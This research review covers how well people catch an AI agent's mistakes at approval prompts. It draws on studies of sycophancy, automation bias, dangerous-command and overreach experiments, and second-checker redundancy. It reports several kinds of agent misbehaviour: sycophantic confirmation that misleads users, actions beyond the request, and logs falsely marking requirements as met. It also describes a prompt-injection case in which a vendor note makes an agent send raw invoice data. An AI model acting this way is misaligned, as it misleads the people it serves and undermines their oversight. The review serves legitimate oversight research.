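Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. It could mislead even a perfectly rational person, according to Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Suppose a user has seen some initial data d₀ and settles on a hypothesis h\*, chosen with probability p(h|d₀). An honest assistant supplies a new example d₁ drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one supplies an example drawn from the world as it would be if h\* were true. The user takes the example for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses users might hold and the examples they might get, the result is

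E[ p(h | d₀, d₁) ] = p(h | d₀)

Users as a group get no closer to the truth, but each one grows more certain of their own hypothesis, h\*, because they keep receiving examples that fit it. Their only error is assuming that the examples are a fair sample.

Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a puzzle about number sequences. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the hidden rule, and received further sequences from GPT-5.1 over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2", and an example like 8-10-12 fits both. Among those who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who got the model's default behaviour. The default group did about as poorly as the group whose model was instructed to confirm their guesses (8.4%), and confidence rose by a similar amount in both. When the model was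 told to flatter participants but not told which sequences to show, 11.8% found the rule, so the choice of examples may do more harm than the compliments. The results on confidence are less reliable than those on discovery, because 16% of the random-number group never gave a final rating, compared with under 2% of the group whose guesses the model confirmed.

This default model had no instructions to persuade anyone. A clerk who asks an agent to confirm that a supplier has changed banks could get similar help.

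Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a much more favourable effect of AI. Chatting with it pulled people away from their initial leanings, even though it was sycophantic. In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing savings between investments or estimating a tax bill, most of them with real money at stake. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for a few minutes or decided straight away. Of the considerations the AI raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. Yet the chats narrowed the gap between people who had started on opposite sides by 0.22 standard deviations, and raised accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version moderated people's leanings less, but still did not push people further apart than no chat did. Of 249 researchers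 surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would drive people apart.

The two experiments differ in how much the user could see. In the number puzzle, all new evidence came through the model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had the whole problem in front of them and had passed questions on it before the chat began, so the AI could add useful arguments but could not hide the facts. A developer who reads the code alongside the agent is more like these participants, while a clerk who knows the supplier's email only from the agent's account is more like the people solving the number puzzle. Confidence rose in both experiments but accuracy rose in only one, so a requester's confidence is poor evidence that the agent was right.

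### What happens in ordinary use

Experiments can exaggerate a problem by creating the conditions for it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They used AI models to rate each conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": distorting the user's picture of reality, replacing the user's value judgements with the AI's, and handing the AI decisions that ought to reflect the user's values. In a severe case of the first kind, an AI might confirm a delusion or supply fabricated information.

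Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential appeared in under 1% of conversations about software development, a little over 1% of those about business and finance, and around 8% of those about relationships. The AI most often distorted reality by validating what the user already believed, and fabrication was uncommon. Most users in these conversations were asking for validation or instructions, and few pushed back.

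The study measures the potential for harm because transcripts mostly don't show actual harm. Sharma and colleagues could not see what a user valued, whether a false belief lasted, or what the user did after the conversation. They looked for signs of actual harm, such as expressions of regret or steps taken on a false premise, and found that users had come to hold a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. They consider these figures a probable lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The higher figures for potential harm include conversations that harmed nobody.

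The low rates are less reassuring about approvals than they seem, because the first stage of the analysis removed purely technical tool use, which would include much agent work. The ratings were also designed to find users losing their grip on reality or on their own values, not ordinary factual mistakes such as a requester's false belief that a folder holds only temporary files.

The users' own ratings may be more relevant. In a separate sample of conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval was below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, often with regret. It was above average where they had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, perhaps because they did not know they had been misled.

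It is less clear whether users want an AI to agree with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave a strongly sycophantic AI 4.47 out of five for respect and an objective one 3.66. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

### From the conversation to the approval

The argument that talking with an agent makes the requester worse at checking its actions has three steps. First, the agent selects the evidence that the requester sees. Second, the requester adopts the agent's account of that evidence. Third, the requester judges the proposed action by that account, so an action based on a false account looks correct. If all three steps hold, the requester's approval adds very little protection against factual errors, and someone outside the conversation should catch more of them.

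It is hard to dispute that the agent selects the evidence a requester sees, since requesters use agents so that they don't have to read everything themselves. The book and number experiments both show that this selection can mislead without a single lie. But the agent doesn't control everything the requester sees. An approval prompt can show the exact command or account number, taken directly from the tool call, and the requester can open the files.

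It is less certain that requesters adopt the agent's account. A shift of 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale leaves many people roughly where they were. Of those who opposed a policy at the start of the 2026 experiments, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, so about half did not. But people have often held their political views for years, while a requester may have no view on whether a supplier has changed banks. Requesters would probably resist the agent's account less in such cases, although none of these experiments tested this.

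A bigger objection is that most of the models were told to persuade, while a working agent normally isn't. Without that instruction, the chat in the book experiment barely affected what people chose. Still, the default model in the number puzzle misled people without it, and in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) spoken conversations with a language model shifted opinions even when the model wasn't explicitly told to persuade. An agent that has read a forged document may, without trying to persuade anyone, report many specific claims that all support the same conclusion, which is the pattern that moved opinions most.

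Conversation can also correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AIs talked people out of conspiracy theories, and other research in which AIs talked people into them. Conlon and Schwardmann's control group is a rough stand-in for an approver who hasn't spoken to the agent, and it did worse than the people who had chatted on tasks with a correct answer. If the agent is usually right, a requester who trusts it will usually be right too. But the approval step exists to catch the agent's mistakes, and an average over all tasks can hide the harm of trusting it when it is wrong, for example if trust improves 99 decisions and ruins the hundredth.

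The step from belief to approval has the least direct support. Most of these studies measured attitudes, and Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. Participants made real choices about books and donations, but little was at stake and there was no wrong answer. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas a clerk can open the supplier's file. Someone about to send 48,000 euros may well check more carefully than someone choosing a free novel. Only experiments that give approvers faulty actions to review can establish how often approvers do check more carefully.

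On this evidence, a persuasive but mistaken agent probably makes the requester more likely to miss factual errors, though the size of the effect is unknown. That strengthens the case for an outside approver who can see the records.

The argument applies less to intent errors, where the requester is still the authority, but the book experiment gives some reason for caution even there. Participants began with their own tastes, and many ended up wanting a book that the model had promoted. An agent might similarly persuade a requester to accept a broader action than they first had in mind, and the requester would then sincerely confirm that they wanted it.

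### Whether oversight wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", making the person who gave an agent a task worse at reviewing its actions over time. The requester has to pursue their own goal while supervising the agent, with more material than they can read. Repeated prompts tire them, and they start approving without much thought. They also get less practice at the work itself and lose the skill they would need to spot a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careful review even less likely.

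They consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did in learning how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation, users' own reports and studies of other tasks, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Conlon and Schwardmann's results point the other way: people who used AI at least weekly were pulled further from their initial leanings than less frequent users, with no sign that they were easier to mislead. However, frequent users may differ from others in many respects, and a four-minute chat is a poor test of the effects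 of supervising agents for months.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer be someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's output is approved. The requester usually does benefit, because approval gets the task done. But an independent approver who reviewed agents' proposals all day would be just as prone to fatigue and loss of skill, so Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

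They also propose recording a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would help a requester who has to approve alone. A clerk who wrote down the expected payee, amount and account number before starting the agent could check the approval prompt against a record the agent had no part in producing.

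## Experiments on people approving an agent's actions

In one recent experiment, people with the most helpful display approved 24% of an AI agent's unsafe actions. In another, 86% of people approved a clearly dangerous command. People let through more or fewer mistakes depending on the kind of mistake and what the screen showed, and they probably let through more after answering more prompts. These experiments resemble real approval prompts more closely than the experiments on opinions and book choices do, because the AI's output could be plainly wrong and someone had to decide whether to let it through.

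### How automation bias works

A clerk with automation bias may look at less evidence than they would if working alone, because the system has already given them an answer. They may also see evidence against the answer and give it too little weight. For example, the clerk might open the supplier's file, see a different account number and conclude that the file is out of date. A link to the file on the approval prompt would make the clerk more likely to open it, but it wouldn't make them more likely to believe what it says.

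*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs. Researchers had usually studied the two separately. The paper explains both as problems of attention, and studies of AI agents still cite this explanation. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A requester who answers email while the agent works is in that position.

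*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a later review, reports that people may also accept a system's output because that takes the least mental effort. Automation bias and complacency, it finds, tend to increase when the workload is high and when the consequences are serious. A large payment may therefore not make the clerk check more carefully.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, uses a standard definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. A clerk who approves the forged invoice makes both errors, because the agent did not flag the email and also proposed the payment.

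### Checking a supplied answer

Survey researchers call checking a supplied answer, instead of producing one's own, dependent verification. For example, a second coder may see the category the first coder gave to a written survey response and decide whether it is right. Approval prompts work the same way. The clerk doesn't have to say which account the supplier uses, only whether the one on the screen is acceptable.

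Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, applied this idea to AI. They took four reasons why checkers let errors through from earlier work on survey coding: people save effort, rely on rules of thumb, go easier on a source they like or trust, and assume that the supplied answer came from a sensible procedure. In their experiment, 2,784 online workers each checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had chosen the figures, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

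Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others did, so they missed more errors but also challenged fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and this small difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The extra work made people more inclined to accept figures without making them less accurate overall. This is still a problem for approvals, because a missed error usually does much more harm than an unnecessary query. Many approval prompts also make rejecting more work than approving, since one keystroke approves the action but a useful rejection needs a reason or a corrected value. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct them. An approver could similarly reject an action and leave the correction to someone else.

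Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier for 1,230 of the participants. Sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Requesters have usually chosen to use an agent, so they may be more favourable to AI than their colleagues, which would be a disadvantage when they approve the agent's actions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference.

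Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the task's rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. People can notice a wrong digit just by comparing two numbers, but to notice a broken rule they have to understand what the number means. A false account number is easy to catch if the supplier's real number is next to it, but very hard to catch otherwise.

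Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without the AI's suggestion, so their experiment can't show how many errors the suggestion caused.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approval prompts themselves. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

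The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
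| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both missed the same 110 commands. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 100 in common (910 × 116 / 1,053). In the joint-miss formula, this difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, so their misses were nearly independent.

Yet the testers added only 6 catches to the classifier's 937, mostly because they caught so little overall. Even if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have added only about 16. They fell short of that because the two tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that some commands were harder for both. With miss rates of 86% for the testers and 11% for the classifier, the correlation can't be higher than about 0.14, so 0.09 is a larger overlap than it looks. A second approver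 can therefore add little even when its errors have a low correlation with the first's.

The value of a second check also depends on which check is already in place. Adding the testers to the classifier raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, while adding the classifier to the testers raised it from 143 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' drop looks like fatigue or habit, although those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. If repetition caused the drop, an independent approver has an advantage when called in occasionally, but not when reviewing a queue of requests from a whole department.

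Unlike real requesters, the testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had no stake in the outcome and lacked a requester's knowledge of what the work needed. A developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully and would know better which commands were out of place, but might also be more impatient to finish. Approval rates are also very high in everyday use, but most everyday prompts are harmless.

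The experiment also tested whether people paid attention more than whether they would believe a false explanation. The agent didn't mislead testers before the dangerous command, so a tester who read the prompt properly had a good chance of seeing the problem. But the clerk with the forged invoice could read every word and still approve. The 13.6% therefore shows how badly inattention alone can weaken an approval step, but not how much further a misleading conversation would weaken it.

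Anthropic published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison. It did not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment. This number matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless.

### Actions outside the request

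Requesters should be good at catching intent errors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested something close to this with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

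One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action, and they approved 40.3% of the actions outside the request. Most (88%) let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts anything outside the assigned task as overreach, but people may welcome help they didn't ask for, so the 40.3% probably overstates how often participants approved something they did not want.

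A better test is whether people approved actions they had already ruled out. Before the simulated day began, another group of 35 set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the overreach reached them as prompts, and they approved 66.8% of it. In 56 of these cases, the person had said before the day began that the assistant should never take that action. They approved 24 of the 56, within minutes of ruling them out, as the whole session took about 11 minutes on average.

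Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the action in context. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a requester's approval reliably reflects what they wanted. It also suggests that stating a view in advance is not enough by itself. The "never" rules automatically stopped 31 overreach actions, but an earlier answer of "never" often had no effect when the software did not enforce it.

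The 66.8% and the 40.3% can't be compared directly, because people who set rules saw prompts only for the categories they had marked "ask", and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended. When automatic decisions are also counted, the rules group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. The gap was similar among the participants Yan had assigned at random.

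For the remaining 44 people, an AI model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. These participants saw far fewer prompts, most of which deserved suspicion, yet they still approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the request. Reducing the number of prompts made no visible difference to their decisions in this short session, though it may help over a working day, as models of tired reviewers imply. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. They had no real money or data at stake, and Yan had written the tasks for them.

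### Checking code after working with an agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) has the participants most like requesters. Each of the 36 participants did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it with their own examples and question the agent about it. They handed the code over once it had passed a set of automatic checks and they were satisfied with it. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

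The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it failed the checks, which revealed the problem. In the last two it passed the checks despite a hidden defect, so these cases resemble a confident but mistaken proposal.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. As in the number puzzle, requesters' confidence would be a poor guide to which of their approvals need a second look.

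In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check of the agent's code beyond the compulsory ones, but in 23 of those cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

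In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of these, they did not recognise what it meant. They may have discounted contrary evidence, as happens in automation bias, or they may not have understood the output. In the other 30 cases they recognised the problem, and they fixed it in 26. The remaining two repairs came about in other ways.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but these rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. An expert colleague may therefore be a better approver than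 a novice requester because the colleague knows more about the work.

The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. They then targeted their checks better and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. In ordinary work, requesters seldom get such prompt feedback on mistakes they let through.

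A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, a reliable agent is harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because most of its mistakes come after a run of successes.

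These defects broke requirements in a written brief that participants could reopen at any time. Even with the requirements available, they had to check whether the code met them. The requester's authority to decide what they want is therefore less useful when the approval prompt describes an action in terms they can't easily test. The rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average would have been quite different with other defects.

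### What the approver sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied how the same actions were displayed to approvers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the approver can't recognise the problem without knowing where the file's contents came from.

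Eighty volunteers who had taken no part in the agent's work each made 12 decisions using one of four displays. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values in the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
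| Those values, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display showed the user's restriction at the top, in the user's own words. Above the buttons, the approver could read one statement that the file contained raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The approver could open the log entries the statement was based on, but the display did not indicate whether the action was forbidden.

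Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it better is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of those displays.

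These participants can reasonably stand in for independent approvers. With only a short description, they approved more than half of the unsafe actions, so being new to the work did little to help them catch these actions. The user's original instructions included some of what a requester would already know. The log showed what the agent had actually done, using facts from a separate recorder rather than the agent's own account. In the accounts office, the manager could see from such a log that the new account number came from an email rather than the supplier's file. The log would not show whether the email was genuine, but the manager would know to check.

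With the last, fuller display, people approved 31 fewer of every 100 unsafe actions than with the first, but also about 6 fewer of every 100 legitimate ones. If only one action in 1,000 were unsafe and these rates held, people using the last display would withhold approval from about 190 more legitimate actions for each additional unsafe one they stopped. The rates probably would not hold when unsafe actions are that rare, and Hossain and colleagues recommend further studies in which violations are less common.

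More detail does not always help people catch an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran the agent with its normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participant and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of those attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that recorded three items added to a food order, although the browser showed two.

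The second study compared three kinds of summary of a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the kinds of summary, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, as it would in the invoice case.

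The third study compared the agent's full log with and without the checklist. Participants found errors faster with the checklist, but their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which was not a meaningful difference. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from accepting more correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

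The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The checklist showed a tick whenever the agent's log recorded a requirement as met, even if that was false, so it repeated some of the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. An independent approver using this checklist would be misled by the same false ticks as the requester. The records that Hossain and colleagues used avoid this problem as long as the recorder is accurate.

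Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how 303 people responded to deliberate deception through an agent, which is even closer to the invoice case, and found widespread susceptibility. One pattern they identify is "task-focused tunneling", which seems more likely to affect a requester trying to finish a task than a colleague who only has to review it. They recommend warnings that interrupt people and checks that take little effort.

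### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have had people work with an agent and then randomly assigned either the requester or a newcomer to approve its next action. Existing experiments provide indirect evidence on parts of that comparison.

| Experiment | Approver's part in the work | Share of items that were bad | Bad items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Took part in a coding session | One prompt per session | 86% |
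| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | Worked with the agent on each task | Two of six tasks, plus two with visible failures | 61% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | None, but imagined having set the task | Half | 46% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Supervised a simulated day | 7 of 18 actions | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues | None | Half | 24% to 55%, depending on the display |

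The people who had worked with an agent on code accepted the most bad items, but this doesn't show that a newcomer would do better, because the experiments used different tasks, errors and displays. The volunteers reviewing actions for Hossain and colleagues had no other job to do, and half of what they saw was bad. Anthropic's testers were also coding, and they met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Either difference could explain the gap, even if having talked with the agent had no effect.

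In a direct test, people would bring their own tasks and work with an agent long enough to absorb its account of the work. The researchers would then plant intent errors and fact errors in the agent's proposals and randomly assign each proposal to the requester, a colleague who sees only the prompt, or a colleague who can also see the records. A useful fourth reviewer would be a teammate who knows what the requester wants but has not talked with the agent. Without this group, the researchers could not separate the harm of talking with the agent from the benefit of knowing the work's purpose.

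If requesters missed 60% of the planted errors and newcomers missed 50%, such an experiment would need about 385 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing intent errors and fact errors separately would take that many decisions per group for each type of error. Anthropic has already recruited more than a thousand testers for a single question, so making the experiment realistic would probably be harder than finding enough people. Requesters need to care about the outcome, and researchers have to plant errors in the requesters' work without doing real damage.

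## Studies of a second human checker

Hospitals, airlines and airports have long had two people do a check that one could do alone, and researchers have measured what the second person adds. Much of this research concerns what the second person knows. In a blind check, the second person does not know the first result. In a primed check, they know it, or the first checker has told them something that could influence them. A manager who can see that the clerk has approved the 48,000-euro payment is making a primed check, and so is a manager who reads the agent's explanation of the new account number.

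### Searching the same images twice

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested both kinds of check. Participants looked for the letter E in noise that resembled a breast X-ray, with the letter F as a decoy. Of the 320 images, 32 contained a target. Participants had to move a small sharpening window across the image to see anything, so the software could record how much they searched and for how long. A coloured frame put them under mild time pressure.

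Some people worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. In the first experiment, with 60 people, second inspectors did not see the first inspector's work. In the second experiment, with 57 people, they saw marks around the targets already found.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: number of people | 20 | 19 | 21 | |
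| Blind: seconds per image | 8.0 | similar | similar | 15.3 |
| Blind: targets found, of 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Blind: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | similar | similar | 3.0 |
| Marks visible: number of people | 19 | 19 | 19 | |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks visible: targets found, of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Marks visible: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

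The partners never worked together. Cymek pooled the results of first and second inspectors afterwards, and a script generated the marks that second inspectors saw. It marked every target correctly for the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter, so the detection figures for the second experiment cover only the last quarter.

In the blind experiment, pairs found 71% of the targets and solo inspectors found 40%. If two solo inspectors' misses were unrelated, they would have found about 64% between them. Pairs did better than that because each member found slightly more than a solo inspector, although this difference was not significant. At the members' own detection rates, pairs with unrelated misses would have found about 73%, so members were not especially likely to catch what their partners missed.

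When marks were visible, second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors, yet pairs still found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, while people working alone found 36%. A second search adds to the first even if it is hurried, and one person missed so many targets that a colleague had plenty left to find. Second inspectors were only about half a second per image faster than people working alone, which could be chance. First inspectors searched for longer than people working alone, though this difference narrowly missed significance. They may have done so because they expected a colleague to see their work. A pair spent more than twice as long on each image as a person working alone.

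Pairs also raised more false alarms, as the theory of approval in series predicts. Second inspectors who saw the first inspector's marks raised very few false alarms, so they seem to have become more reluctant to add marks themselves. In an approval queue, managers with the same reluctance would seldom query what a clerk has passed.

The last quarter of the second experiment most resembles an approval. An unmarked image meant that a colleague with a perfect record had found nothing, much as a clerk's approval means that the clerk saw no problem. In fact, the scripted colleague had missed all nine targets. Second inspectors found about as many of them as people working alone did, so the false reassurance had little visible effect, although groups of 19 are too small to rule out a moderate one. Unlike an unmarked image, however, the clerk's approval comes with an explanation about a change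 of bank. Cymek did not test whether people would notice that an explanation was wrong.

Seeing the first checker's result seems to do more harm when the second checker is busy or the first is very reliable. In an earlier study by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. Second checkers who could see a highly reliable colleague's decisions checked substantially less and found fewer defects, while those who couldn't see them did not. Cymek also describes an older study of document checking, in which second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a reliable first reader, but not after an unreliable one. A manager usually reviews payments in between other work, and may look only briefly at those approved by a clerk who rarely makes mistakes.

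Evidence from real screening shows a smaller effect. In a Dutch breast-screening programme, which Cymek cites, second readers found slightly more cancers when they could not see the first reader's result, but they also raised slightly more false alarms.

### When someone else is also watching

Social loafing means putting in less effort because someone else shares the task. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Checking also takes effort, and it's much harder to see whether a colleague has read a screen properly than whether they are pulling on a rope.

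Aviation researchers suspected this effect when a second crew member failed to help. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a simplified flight simulation with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in crews of two. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If two people's lapses were unrelated, a crew should have missed only about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions.

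The events were not hard to notice, since students without an automated aid in a companion experiment missed an average of only 0.18 of six such events, against 2.44 for students with one. But the co-pilot in each crew also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and only the pilot could press the response buttons. An approver with a veto and some uninterrupted time is better placed to catch errors than these co-pilots were. A parallel study by Mosier and colleagues found the same errors in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

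Skitka found that explaining these typical errors to participants beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.6, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but did not help them notice unannounced events. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. A line on an approval prompt asking people to check carefully may also have little effect.

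*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured how hard each person was trying, which Skitka didn't. The 36 participants ran three tasks in a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One task was to supervise an automated process, and participants could check each of its 144 decisions by opening the raw data. People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while people who believed that a partner was checking the same process fully checked 85.

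Two partners together covered 125 decisions, not significantly more than the 112 one person covered alone. If each partner had checked as often as a solo participant, with the overlap left to chance, they would have covered about 137. A study of 36 people is too small to rule out a real gain, but the pairs got little extra coverage for the added work. Two partners made 169 checks, 57 more than one person, to cover 13 more decisions. The pairs' advantage was also clearest at the start. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and people with a partner slightly less.

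The automation in that experiment never failed, but it did in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), where people with a partner found 25% fewer of the failures than people working alone. Even a pair's combined result was no better than one person's. But when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had also found that expected feedback reduced loafing, among 46 people doing a similar task.

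These pairs gained so little because both partners put in less effort. In the image searches, by contrast, the first inspector kept up full effort, so anything the second found was a gain. Two people who both slacken can still do better than one. If one person alone catches 60% of faults and two people's misses are unrelated, a pair loses its advantage only when each member's rate falls to about 37%. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

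Psychologists explain loafing by what people expect their effort to achieve. Someone who thinks that a colleague will catch the error anyway, or that nobody will know who missed it, has less reason to look. People therefore loaf more when their partner is very good, when both do exactly the same job, and when the firm judges only the joint result. They loaf less when the task is hard, when each person has a distinct part, and when they expect someone to assess their individual work. A partner who performs badly can make people try harder.

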